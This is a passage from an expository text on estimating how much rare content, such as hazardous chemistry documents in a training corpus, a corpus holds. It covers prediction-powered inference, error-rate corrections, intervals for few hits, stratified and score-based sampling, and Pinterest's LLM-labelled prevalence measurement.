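### Prediction-powered inference and its tuning weight

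In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference as a way to combine a machine-learning model's output with a small number of human labels. For the share of documents with the target property, the estimate is:

estimated share = mean prediction in the corpus + mean of (y − prediction) in the labelled sample

Multiplying both sides by N gives the difference estimator. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that the two formulas are identical and that the machine-learning literature has not fully acknowledged this. The basic version of prediction-powered inference therefore gives 250,000 here, the same as the difference estimator with the flag as its prediction.

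A later version, called PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the predictions count:

estimated share = mean of y in the labelled sample + λ × (mean of x in the corpus − mean of x in the labelled sample)

With λ = 0 the analyst uses the labels alone, and with λ = 1 the formula becomes basic prediction-powered inference. Mozer shows that the formula is the regression estimator with λ in place of b.

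We can find the best λ by writing out the variance. The mean of x in the corpus is a known number, so only the sample means vary:

variance = [Var(y) − 2λ × Cov(x, y) + λ² × Var(x)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(x, y)/Var(x). If the proxy flags a share p of the corpus, Var(x) is p(1 − p) and Cov(x, y) is p(1 − p) × (precision − miss rate), so the best λ is the precision minus the miss rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtain the same result in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, with an extra factor that is close to 1 when the corpus is much larger than the sample. They also prove that, for a yes-or-no proxy and a large sample, no other standard estimator using the same data has a smaller variance.

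Song and colleagues use the same algebra to show that, with few labels and a large corpus, basic prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone only if Var(x) is less than twice Cov(x, y). For a yes-or-no proxy, the precision has to exceed the miss rate by more than 50 percentage points. A keyword list with 30% precision fails that test, but a large model with 80% precision would pass. The usual guarantee that prediction-powered inference remains valid however bad the predictions are means only that the estimate is unbiased, and it can still be less precise than one from the labels alone.

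With the best λ, the proxy reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of its correlation with the target. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive this for comparing machine-translation systems, but the algebra is the same for any average. In the example, the correlation is 0.53, so the variance falls by 28%. The 10,000 labels are then as informative as about 13,900 labels without a proxy, a figure that Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, call the effective sample size. A negative correlation saves as many labels as a positive one of the same size, because λ can be negative too.

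The saving assumes that the analyst knows the best λ, but in practice they estimate it from the labelled sample. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation is stronger than 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.1 with 102 labels and about 0.3 with 13, so a weak proxy can make the estimate worse when labels are scarce.

When running the proxy on the whole corpus is impractical, an analyst can run it on a random million documents and estimate the number of flagged documents in the corpus to within about 10,000. With a λ of 0.3, this contributes an uncertainty of 3,000 hazardous documents, which is negligible next to the standard error of 48,000 from the labels. Running the proxy on the other 99 million documents would hardly improve the estimate.

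According to Mozer, the real novelty of prediction-powered inference is that it extends to quantities other than averages, such as regression coefficients. For a total, the survey formulas are enough. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a weighted version for samples that over-represent some groups. After weighting, the labelled sample must still represent the same population as the full dataset, and checking this is a separate problem.

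### Correcting with known error rates

Another approach works backwards from the errors of the proxy. Flagged documents are either hazardous ones that the proxy caught or harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

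Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that recall must exceed the false positive rate, meaning that the proxy must do better than random guessing. If the analyst knows both rates exactly, the estimate is unbiased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers the more realistic case in which the analyst estimates both rates from labelled items and puts the estimates into the formula.

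In the chemist's random sample of 10,000, recall is 33/35, or 94.3%, and the false positive rate is 77/9,965, or 0.77%. The corrected prevalence is (1% − 0.77%)/(94.3% − 0.77%), or 0.243%, which is 243,000 documents.

This method is attractive because the error rates can come from somewhere else. A developer who knows a classifier's recall and false positive rate from an earlier test could estimate the prevalence in a new corpus without labelling any of it. But the false positive rate has to be extremely accurate when the target property is rare, because the formula subtracts it from a flagged share that is barely larger. With the recall fixed at 94%, small changes in the false positive rate have these effects:

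| False positive rate | Estimated hazardous documents |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 428,000 |
| 0.7% | 322,000 |
| 0.8% | 215,000 |
| 1.1% | below zero |

A test on 10,000 harmless documents would measure the false positive rate only to within about 0.16 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means there could be anywhere from roughly 150,000 to 500,000 hazardous documents. Recall matters much less. If recall were 84% instead of 94%, the estimate would rise from 322,000 to 360,000.

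For more common properties, the usual problem is that the proxy barely distinguishes items that have the property from items that don't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the variance grows in proportion to 1/(recall − false positive rate)². Chen, Lu and colleagues tested this on human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled and used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Recall exceeded the false positive rate by only 0.14 to 0.46, so the correction multiplied the variance by about 5 to 50.

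They then computed a 90% confidence interval for one chatbot's share of wins on each of 1,000 random splits of the data. The average width was 27 to 30 percentage points for prediction-powered inference with the best λ, and 35 to 44 points with λ = 1. With the error-rate correction, it was 76 to 96 points, covering most of the range from 0 to 100%. Chen, Lu and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the correction has a larger variance than basic prediction-powered inference unless the proxy is perfect.

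### Choosing an estimator

The table compares the estimates from the chemist's single random sample. The true total is 319,800, and the standard errors are calculated from the true rates in the corpus.

| Estimator | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 350,000 | 56,000 |
| Ratio | 318,000 | 48,000 |
| Difference, or prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 250,000 | 85,000 |
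| Regression, or prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 320,000 | 48,000 |
| Error-rate correction | 243,000 | 91,000 |

The regression estimator is the best default when the labelled sample is a random sample of the corpus and contains enough hazardous documents to estimate the slope. The ratio estimator is about as good for rare content and simpler to explain. It is the natural choice when the proxy is a count and the target should be proportional to it. The difference estimator suits a proxy that already predicts the label accurately, such as a good model judge. It is exactly unbiased even in a small sample, because it doesn't require estimating a slope. The error-rate correction makes sense only when labels from the corpus are unavailable and there is good reason to think that error rates measured on other data also apply to the corpus.

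If the analyst can sample flagged and unflagged documents separately, the choice of formula no longer matters and the standard error falls to about 20,000 with 11,000 labels. Most of that reduction comes from labelling 1,000 flagged documents instead of 110.

When a proxy gives a score instead of a flag, the hazardous share may rise slowly at low scores and steeply at high ones, so a straight line may fit badly. Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated ratings on a short scale and found that estimating the average label separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than fitting a single slope. All the corrected estimates still had about the right coverage, meaning their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

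To divide any of these totals among parts of the corpus, the analyst has to calculate a separate correction for each part. Suppose half of the flagged documents are forum posts with a precision of 50%, and the other half are news articles with a precision of 10%. Applying the overall precision of 30% to both halves gives 150,000 hazardous documents in each, but the actual numbers are 250,000 forum posts and 50,000 news articles. Mozer describes the same problem in experiments where a model scores the essays of two groups of students.

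### Intervals when there are few hits

We return now to the chemist's separate samples, with 300 hits among 1,000 flagged documents and 2 among 10,000 unflagged ones. The usual confidence interval treats the estimate as normally distributed, meaning that its chance errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For a group of N documents, of which a share r of the n labelled ones are hazardous, the standard error of the estimated number is:

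N × √[r(1 − r)/n]

This gives standard errors of 14,500 for the flagged group and 14,000 for the unflagged group. The two samples are independent, so the standard error of the total is √(14,500² + 14,000²), or about 20,100. The normal interval for the total runs from about 280,000 to 359,000.

The approximation is good for the flagged group. It gives 272,000 to 328,000 hazardous documents, and more careful methods change the limits by only about a thousand. For the unflagged group, it gives −7,600 to 47,200. That lower limit is impossible, because a count can't be negative and the chemist has already found two hazardous documents in that group.

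The approximation fails because a bell curve fits poorly when the expected number of hits is only two. If the true miss rate is 0.02%, samples of 10,000 unflagged documents contain two hazardous documents (hits) on average, but about 14% contain none and about 5% contain five or more. The distribution is lopsided because counts can go well above two but not below zero. The standard error also depends on the number of hits, so a sample with fewer hits than average gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. With no hits, the interval runs from zero to zero. At this miss rate, intervals that should exclude the true rate 5% of the time exclude it about 14% of the time, nearly always because the sample contained no hits.

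The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the bell curve by working directly with the probabilities of each count. Its upper limit is the miss rate u at which a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing two hits or fewer:

(1 − u)ⁿ + n × u × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ + [n(n − 1)/2] × u² × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻² = 0.025

With n = 10,000, u is about 0.072%. The lower limit is about 0.0024%, the rate at which the chance of two or more hits would be only 2.5%. Multiplying both by 99 million gives a range of about 2,400 to 71,500 missed documents.

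Two other intervals are common. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error separately at each limit, so it can be lopsided. The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about a rate as a probability distribution. The Jeffreys interval effectively adds half a hit and half a non-hit to the data. The last column of the table gives the recall each range implies if the precision is exactly 30%.

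| Interval | Missed documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −7,600 to 47,200 | 86% to 103% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2,400 to 71,500 | 81% to 99% |
| Wilson | 5,400 to 72,200 | 81% to 98% |
| Jeffreys | 4,100 to 63,500 | 83% to 99% |

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares how often confidence intervals from different methods contain the true value. For samples of 20 items, averaged over all possible rates, 95% intervals contained it 85.1% of the time with the normal method, 97.7% with Clopper–Pearson, 95.3% with Wilson and 95.1% with Jeffreys. Clopper–Pearson is the safest choice for the number of missed documents because its coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Jeffreys is better for someone who wants intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average.

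Recall and the total depend on both samples, so their intervals must account for the uncertainty in both. Webber studied this problem for lawyers who have to show that a search of a large archive found most of the relevant documents, and he recommends a simulation. For a large corpus, the computer draws a plausible precision from a beta distribution (a probability distribution for rates) with parameters 300.5 and 700.5, and a plausible miss rate from another with parameters 2.5 and 9,998.5. It calculates the total and the recall from them, repeats the process 40,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval for each. Webber's full version also allows for the documents reviewers have already read, which matters only when the samples are a large part of the corpus.

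In the example, this method gives a total between about 288,000 and 372,000 and a recall between about 82% and 99%. The normal interval for the total is almost as wide but too low at both ends. The uncertainty about recall comes almost entirely from the two misses, so labelling more flagged documents would hardly reduce it.

Webber tested nine methods on simulated archives of 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which between 0.3% and 11.5% were relevant. The normal interval for recall contained the true value 86% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while the recommended method reached 95%. A common correction, adding two hits and two non-hits to each sample before using the normal formula, lowered the normal interval's rate to 83%. This correction works well for a single proportion, but here it would turn two misses into four and double the estimated number of missed documents to about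 39,600.

Some practical guides give a minimum number of labels instead. Martinon and colleagues suggest normal intervals for at least 50 labels, or 50 in each group if the analyst samples groups separately. With fewer, they suggest the *bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled data. They validated their software on simulated data in which 55% of the items had the target property. For rare content, the number of hits matters more than the number of labels. The normal interval fails for the chemist even with 10,000 labels on unflagged items, 200 times the suggested minimum.

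The simple bootstrap would not help her either. Most resamples of her 10,000 labels would contain between zero and five hits, which gives a range of 0 to 49,500 missed documents. If she had found no hits, every resample would also contain none.

Even if a sample of 10,000 unflagged documents contains no hits, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is about 36,500 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 89%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to label fewer unflagged documents. In this corpus, a sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would contain no hits 82% of the time, and the estimated recall would then be 100%.

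### When the labelled sample also trained the proxy

All of these methods require the proxy's errors on the labelled sample to resemble its errors on the rest of the corpus. That is unlikely if the proxy was trained on the same labels, because a classifier usually does better on its training documents.

In the extreme case, a classifier memorises every label in the sample and flags 1 million documents in the corpus. It makes no errors on the sample, so the correction in the difference estimator is zero. The estimate is 1 million hazardous documents, even if only 30% of the flagged documents are hazardous. The standard error of the correction is also zero, so the interval has zero width however wrong the estimate is.

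Song and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect when estimating how house prices relate to income and to the brightness of lights at night. They trained a model to predict prices using 1,000 outside records and the same 1,000 labelled records that they later used for the correction. The 90% confidence intervals contained the true values only 51% of the time for income and 54% for lights, and they were less than half as wide as intervals from the labels alone. When the model was trained only on the outside records, the intervals contained the true values close to 90% of the time.

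Reusing the labels did almost no harm when there were 23,000 outside records, because the 1,000 reused records had little influence on the model. Estimating a single slope from a large labelled sample is usually safe for the same reason, but training a classifier with millions of parameters on it is not.

The simplest remedy is to set some labels aside for the estimate and never train on them. If there are too few labels for that, the developer can use *cross-fitting*, which divides the labelled sample into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them to predict the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. Each label is then compared with a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Song and colleagues stress that choices about features and settings must also be made using only the training parts. Cross-fitting makes the intervals valid but not necessarily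 narrow. With a weak model for house prices, the intervals were about as wide as those from the labels alone, and sometimes wider.

The same problem can arise with a keyword list. Suppose the analyst reads the two hazardous documents that the list missed and adds their distinctive terms to it. The new list would flag both, so its recall measured on the old sample would be 100%. But the list might still miss most of the other 19,800 or so hazardous documents, and the analyst would need a fresh sample to find out.

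## Choosing which documents to label when the content is rare

Reading documents takes the most effort in a proxy estimate, so the chemist has to choose carefully which ones to read. In the corpus of 100 million documents, the keyword list flags 1 million, and 319,800 documents are hazardous. If she labels a simple random sample of 11,000, she can expect to find about 35 hazardous documents. For rare content, the standard error as a share of the estimated total is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of hazardous documents found. Here that is 1/√35, or about 17%, and halving it would take four times as many labels.

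Using the flag to correct the estimate reduces the error only to about 14%, because the flag's estimated precision still depends on about 33 hits among 110 flagged documents.

This is a small gain from a list that catches 94% of the hazardous documents. The gain depends on the correlation between flag and hazard. Let f be the share of documents that the list flags, h the share that are hazardous, and b the share that are both:

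correlation² = (b − fh)² / [f(1 − f) × h(1 − h)]

When flags and hazards are both rare, fh is negligible and 1 − f and 1 − h are close to 1. This leaves:

correlation² ≈ b²/(fh) = (b/f) × (b/h) = precision × recall

In the example, the squared correlation is 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.28, so the correlation is 0.53. Catching every hazardous document at the same precision would raise the squared correlation only to 0.30, because the list would still contain about 700,000 false positives.

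### Sampling flagged and unflagged documents separately

The flag is much more useful for choosing which documents to label. The chemist's separate samples of 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged documents reduce the standard error to about 6%. Statisticians call sampling each group separately *stratified sampling*, and they call each group a *stratum*.

The best split follows from the variance. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the two groups, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the labels within them, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of labels:

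variance of the total = (N₁s₁)²/n₁ + (N₂s₂)²/n₂

Moving one label from the second group to the first lowers the first term by about (N₁s₁)²/n₁² and raises the second by about (N₂s₂)²/n₂². These changes are equal at the best split, so the number of labels in each group should be proportional to its size times its standard deviation. This is called *Neyman allocation*.

A yes-or-no label with rate r has a standard deviation of √[r(1 − r)], which is 0.458 for the flagged documents and 0.0141 for the unflagged ones. Multiplying each standard deviation by its group's size gives 458,000 and 1,400,000, so about a quarter of the labels should go to flagged documents.

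| Design | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Expected hits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | about 110 | about 10,890 | 35 | 16.8% |
| Random sample, corrected with the flag | about 110 | about 10,890 | 35 | 14.3% |
| Separate samples, first split | 1,000 | 10,000 | 302 | 6.3% |
| Separate samples, equal split | 5,500 | 5,500 | 1,651 | 6.2% |
| Separate samples, optimal split | 2,700 | 8,300 | about 815 | 5.5% |

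The equal split finds twice as many hazardous documents as the optimal split but gives a noisier estimate of the total. Most of the extra documents it finds refine the estimate of precision, which is already well known, while the estimate of how many hazardous documents were missed becomes less certain.

The chemist doesn't know the standard deviations before she starts, but a rough guess is enough. If she thought the miss rate was ten times lower than it is, she would split the labels almost equally, and the standard error would be 6.3% instead of 5.5%. Guessing zero is much worse, because the formula then puts every remaining label in the flagged group. This can happen if she bases her guess on a small pilot sample and finds no hits among the unflagged documents.

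The best split also depends on what she wants to estimate. Most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the missed documents, so the same kind of calculation for recall assigns about 230 labels to flagged documents and 10,770 to unflagged ones.

### What a sample with no hits can show

Suppose the chemist labels 10,000 unflagged documents and finds nothing hazardous. If the miss rate is u, the chance of finding nothing in n labels is (1 − u)ⁿ, or about e^(−nu). This equals 5% when nu is ln 20, or about 3. So when n labels yield no hits, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

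With 10,000 labels the limit is 0.03%, which is 29,700 documents out of 99 million. (The Clopper–Pearson limit of 36,500 given earlier is higher because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

To show that the list missed fewer than 3,000 documents, she would need about 3 × 99 million/3,000 = 99,000 labels with no hits. At a minute per page, that is 1,650 hours of reading. The test would also probably fail unless the list had missed far fewer than 3,000. If it had missed 1,000, a sample of 99,000 would contain no hits only 37% of the time. For an 80% chance of no hits, the list would have to have missed about 220 or fewer.

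A second proxy can make the estimate more precise without much lowering the upper limit on missed documents. Suppose a broader list of chemistry terms marks another 5 million documents, including 18,000 of the 19,800 that the first list missed. With three groups and the optimal split of labels, the standard error falls to 3.5%. But the remaining 94 million documents would receive only about 3,900 labels, and 93% of such samples would contain no hits. For a sample with no hits, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 72,000 missed documents in that group, even though the true number is 1,800.

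### Drawing documents by score

When the proxy is a score, each document can have its own chance of being in the sample. The analyst then divides each label by that chance, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*:

target total = sum over labelled documents of y / (probability of labelling the document)

A hazardous document with a 1 in 500 chance of selection appears in one sample out of 500 on average and counts as 500 documents when it does, so its average contribution to the estimate is exactly one. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every document has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

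As in Neyman allocation, a document's optimal chance of selection is proportional to the standard deviation of its label. If a document has a small probability s of being hazardous, that standard deviation is about √s. A document with a hundred times the probability should therefore have about ten times the chance of selection.

A few very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 10,000 of the hazardous documents use coded language and score so low that each has a one in a million chance of selection. About 99% of samples would contain none of them. The estimate would then be about 3% too low on average, and the labelled data would contain no sign of the error. In the other 1%, a single one of these documents would add a million to the estimate, making it about four times the true total. These documents alone contribute a standard error of 100,000, more than five times that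 of the best two-group design.

Giving every document a minimum chance of selection limits how much the coded documents can add to the standard error. If the chemist draws half of her 11,000 labels uniformly, every document has at least about a 1 in 18,200 chance of selection, and the coded documents contribute a standard error of at most 13,500. However, she then has only half as many labels to direct by score.

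### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses score-based sampling to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year. Meta had earlier released open-source code for similar sampling.

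The target is the share of views that went to violating content on a given day, so an image seen a million times counts a million times. (For a training corpus, the number of tokens could take the place of views.) Models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules give each item a risk score, and items without a score get a substitute such as the day's median. The system then calculates a sampling weight:

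sampling weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small number ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a γ of about 0.5 would be better, by the square-root argument above. Setting γ to 1 finds more violations but gives larger weights to the violations with low scores.

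To draw the sample in one pass, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item and computes −ln(U)/weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, so items with higher weights are more likely to be chosen. A large language model then labels each sampled item using the item's images and text and an expert-reviewed policy description. It returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence level.

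If p is an item's chance of selection on a single draw and y is 1 for a violation, the estimate is:

prevalence = sum of (views × y/p) / sum of (views/p)

With Pinterest's settings, views/p is inversely proportional to the score plus ε, so a violation with a score of 0.009 counts about 100 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. The system calculates a 95% confidence interval for each estimate. It also records where each sampled item's views came from, so one sample can give separate figures by country, part of the site or age of content.

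The risk scores affect which items enter the sample but never serve as labels. If the scores get worse, the intervals should widen, but the estimate should remain unbiased. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it samples with both the old and new versions and checks that the two estimates agree within their uncertainty.

Before launch, the language model has to meet a minimum standard on items that policy experts have labelled. After launch, human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on new expert labels. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%.

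With the same number of labels, score-based sampling raised the share of violating items in the sample, compared with sampling by views alone, by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The language model labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times the human rate, and costs about 95% less per thousand labels. Measurements that used to be monthly or quarterly are now daily.

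In one policy area, 10,000 labels a day give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative change from one week to another. In another area, 100,000 labels a day give the same chance of detecting a 6.5% change. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case. They find that changes in topics and in how the model applies the rules often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

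Outsiders can't check the estimates because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential. Finding more violating items also doesn't improve precision by the same factor. In the chemist's corpus, the optimal split finds 23 times as many hits as a random sample but reduces the variance only about ninefold.

Pinterest also monitors Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one of 100 labels has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 4. This measure detects dominant weights well, but it doesn't account for the benefit of sampling where the hits are. When the chemist switches from her first split to the optimal one, her effective sample size falls from about 10,200 to 8,500, even though her estimate becomes more precise.

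In a later version of the paper, Dobi and colleagues describe choosing the settings for a new policy by trying γ at 0 and 1 for a few days, then raising it only until the sample has enough violations, while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. Their simulations give good results for γ between about 0.5 and 2 and much worse results above 2.

Even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate an estimate of rare content. A rate of 0.1% would add about 99,000 documents, five times the true number, to the chemist's estimate of what the keyword list missed. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to keep false positives as low as possible without losing too much recall.

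Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected estimate, but applies the error-rate correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. By the rule of three, a model would have to label about 30,000 harmless items without a false positive to show that its rate is below the threshold. When the estimate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest reruns the labelling and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts, because a few of them may explain the whole change.

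### Planning the number of labels

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate the number of labels a study needs to detect a change of a given size. Its rule of thumb is that, with a random labelled sample and a much larger unlabelled dataset, the variance reduction described in the previous section lowers the number of labels needed by a fraction R², the squared correlation between the proxy and the target. For a yes-or-no proxy, the paper shows how to calculate R² from the prevalence, recall and false positive rate, which developers often publish.

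In a test on 33,126 skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma, the best model scored a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in prevalence took 1,334 labels without the model and 1,296 with it, only 3% fewer, because the model's R² was below 0.05.

Correcting a random sample with a classifier saves fewer labels when the content is rare. For example, a hypothetical classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has an R² of 0.36 at a prevalence of 50%, so the correction saves 36% of the labels. At a prevalence of 1.8%, R² is 0.04 and the saving is 4%. The analyst can save about 36% at that same low prevalence by using the classifier to divide the documents into two groups and labeling equal numbers from each.

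The difference is even larger in the chemist's corpus. To reduce the standard error to 5%, she would need about 125,000 labels from a simple random sample, or about 90,000 if she corrected the estimate with the flag. With separate samples and the optimal split, she would need about 13,500.

The rule of thumb can also underestimate how many labels are needed if the unlabelled dataset is small. In a study of pancreas cells, Chen, Guo and Li had a predictor with an R² of 0.97, which should have reduced the number of labels needed from 785 to about 24. They actually needed 325, because there were only 500 unlabelled cells. Their formulas also rely on normal approximations, which were less accurate for small samples of highly skewed data. Data on rare content is highly skewed, and a pilot of 1,000 random documents from the chemist's corpus would contain only about three hits from which to estimate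 R².

### Spending a fixed budget in one or more waves

With a fixed number of labels, the analyst can instead choose documents to make the estimate as precise as possible. When a correction uses the model's predictions, the optimal chance of selecting a document is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of its prediction. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, warn that this rule is fragile because analysts have to estimate those errors. If the model is confident but wrong about a document, that document gets a small chance of selection and therefore a large weight.

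OPAL uses a smooth curve to relate the model's uncertainty about an item to the item's chance of being selected for labelling, so that one bad uncertainty estimate has less influence. It chooses the curve that minimises the estimated variance of the quantity the analyst wants. In a test on 19,596 chest X-rays, OPAL was used to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. Its estimates were as precise as those from labelling nearly three times as many X-rays at random without a model, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Random labelling with the same model gave a smaller gain.

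This result may not carry over to rare content, since a third of these X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The classifier was also trained on the dataset that supplied the test images. If its training data included some of those images, the measured gain would be too high, but the intervals would still be valid because the images to label were chosen at random.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a way to adjust any score-based sampling rule so that the estimate's variance is no higher than with the original rule or with uniform sampling. This protects against scores so poor that using them would give a worse estimate than ignoring them.

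Another option is to label documents in several waves and use the early labels to choose which documents to label later. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a uniform random sample that uses a quarter or a third of the budget. They use it to learn where the proxy makes the largest errors, then sample more heavily there.

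In five simulated studies, including ones on house prices, proteins and tree cover, this method gave up to 1.8 times the effective sample size of a single uniform wave with the same kind of correction. Six waves were sometimes slightly better than two, but 26 were no better than six. The proof that the intervals are valid requires every item's chance of selection to stay above a fixed minimum and the sampling rule to stabilize as the dataset grows.

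Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, also sample in waves, to measure how toxicity in online comments varies with conversation structure. They tested their method on fully labelled collections, including 1.25 million news comments of which 7.6% were toxic. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, its intervals were 25% narrower than those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. Uniform sampling would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match that width.

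More seriously, 95% intervals from PPI++ with uniform samples contained the true value only 55% of the time in the worst case. Some of the quantities depended heavily on a few comments in short threads, and small uniform samples rarely included those comments. These quantities were slopes, not totals, but an estimate of rare content has the same weakness when it depends on a few hits.

Kluger and Bates labelled 10% to 25% of the items in their studies, whereas the chemist can label only about one document in 9,000. If she spent a quarter of her budget on a uniform first wave, she would label 2,750 documents, of which about nine would be hazardous. More than half of the time, the keyword list would already have flagged all of the hazardous ones. She would then have no evidence, when choosing the later waves, that the unflagged documents needed labels. She would do better to sample flagged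 and unflagged documents separately, starting with the first wave, and to keep a minimum chance of selection for every document in the later waves.

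## Checking the estimate against fuller measurement

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for faulty labels or a proxy ratio taken from the wrong kind of data. To find errors like these, an investigator has to measure the target property more fully than the estimate required and compare the results. She can label everything in a small subset, rerun the method on a fully labeled dataset, or draw a fresh random sample from the corpus.

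### Three kinds of check

Suppose the chemist reads every post in a forum archive of 10,000 documents. She then knows exactly how many hazardous documents the archive holds and which ones the keyword list missed. If the archive resembled her corpus of 100 million, the list would flag about 100 documents, 30 of them hazardous, and miss 2 other hazardous ones. Two missed documents are too few to measure recall, and one forum is unlikely to resemble a whole corpus, because its posts share authors, topics and slang. Labelling every document in a subset is most useful for learning what kinds of document the list misses.

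The check can't reveal a bad proxy if the subset is the same sample used to calculate the ratio. The ratio is that sample's target total divided by its proxy total, so multiplying it by the same proxy total always gives back the target total exactly.

In a replay, an investigator takes a fully labelled dataset, hides most of the labels, runs the method and compares the estimate with the known answer. Repeating this with thousands of random draws shows how often the 95% intervals contain the true value and how many labels a sampling design saves, neither of which can be learned from a single estimate on one corpus. But the results may not carry over to a training corpus, where hazardous text may be much rarer than anything in the replayed dataset.

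A fresh random sample from the corpus tests the estimate itself. Suppose the chemist had used the old ratio of 0.4 and claimed 400,000 hazardous documents, when the true number is 319,800. An estimate from a simple random sample of 10,000 documents has a standard error of 56,000, so it would differ significantly from her claim, at the usual 5% level, only about 30% of the time. With separate samples of 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged documents, the standard error is about 20,000, and she would detect the error about 98% of the time. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence unless the sample was large enough to reveal an error that matters. If she adjusts the ratio to fit the fresh sample, she needs another sample to test the new ratio.

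### Correct totals and correct items

A proxy can be right about nearly every item and still give the wrong total, or give the right total despite errors on many items. The table compares two hypothetical lists with the keyword list from the set of 1,000 documents, 20 of which are hazardous.

| List | False alarms | Misses | Documents classified correctly | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
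| Original keyword list | 35 | 5 | 96% | 50 |
| List that flags 20 harmless documents | 20 | 20 | 96% | 20 |
| List that flags nothing | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0 |

The list that flags only harmless documents gets the total exactly right without finding a single hazardous one. The list that flags nothing has the highest accuracy and the worst recall. Two sums explain the difference:

number of wrong items = false alarms + misses

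error in the flagged count = false alarms − misses

A proxy used as a filter must let through few wrong items. If it is used only to count items, its errors cancel out as long as false alarms and misses are equal in number, but they would no longer be equal in a corpus with more news reports.

If the analyst corrects the count with a labelled sample, the proxy's false positives and false negatives no longer need to cancel out. Item-level agreement still matters, because the more closely the proxy agrees with the labels, the fewer labels she needs. It also matters when she divides the total among parts of the corpus, because she would pick the wrong websites if she used the list with the perfect count.

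### Scaling factors at a Canadian reactor

Engineers can compare scaling-factor estimates with laboratory measurements of the same material. During the refurbishment of Bruce Unit 1, a CANDU reactor in Canada, between 2009 and 2012, workers collected 26 smear samples from the reactor vault. The samples represented packages of radioactive waste.

The estimates for nickel-63, strontium-90 and plutonium isotopes were typically within a factor of ten of the measured activity. The scaling factors gave no reliable estimates for tritium and carbon-14, which have also caused trouble in several countries. Estimates this rough justify at most one significant figure. Even that suggests too much precision, because if an estimate of 3 may be off by a factor of ten, the true value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 30.

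A repository's total would be more accurate, because some of these errors cancel. Suppose the ratios are log-normal with a geometric standard deviation of 3, the packages hold equal amounts of the key nuclide, and engineers know the mean ratio exactly. The standard error of the total is then about 30% for 26 packages and 5% for 1,000. Engineers can't tell from one reactor vault's samples whether the same factors would work for incinerator ash or resins.

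### A replay with 1.7 million comments

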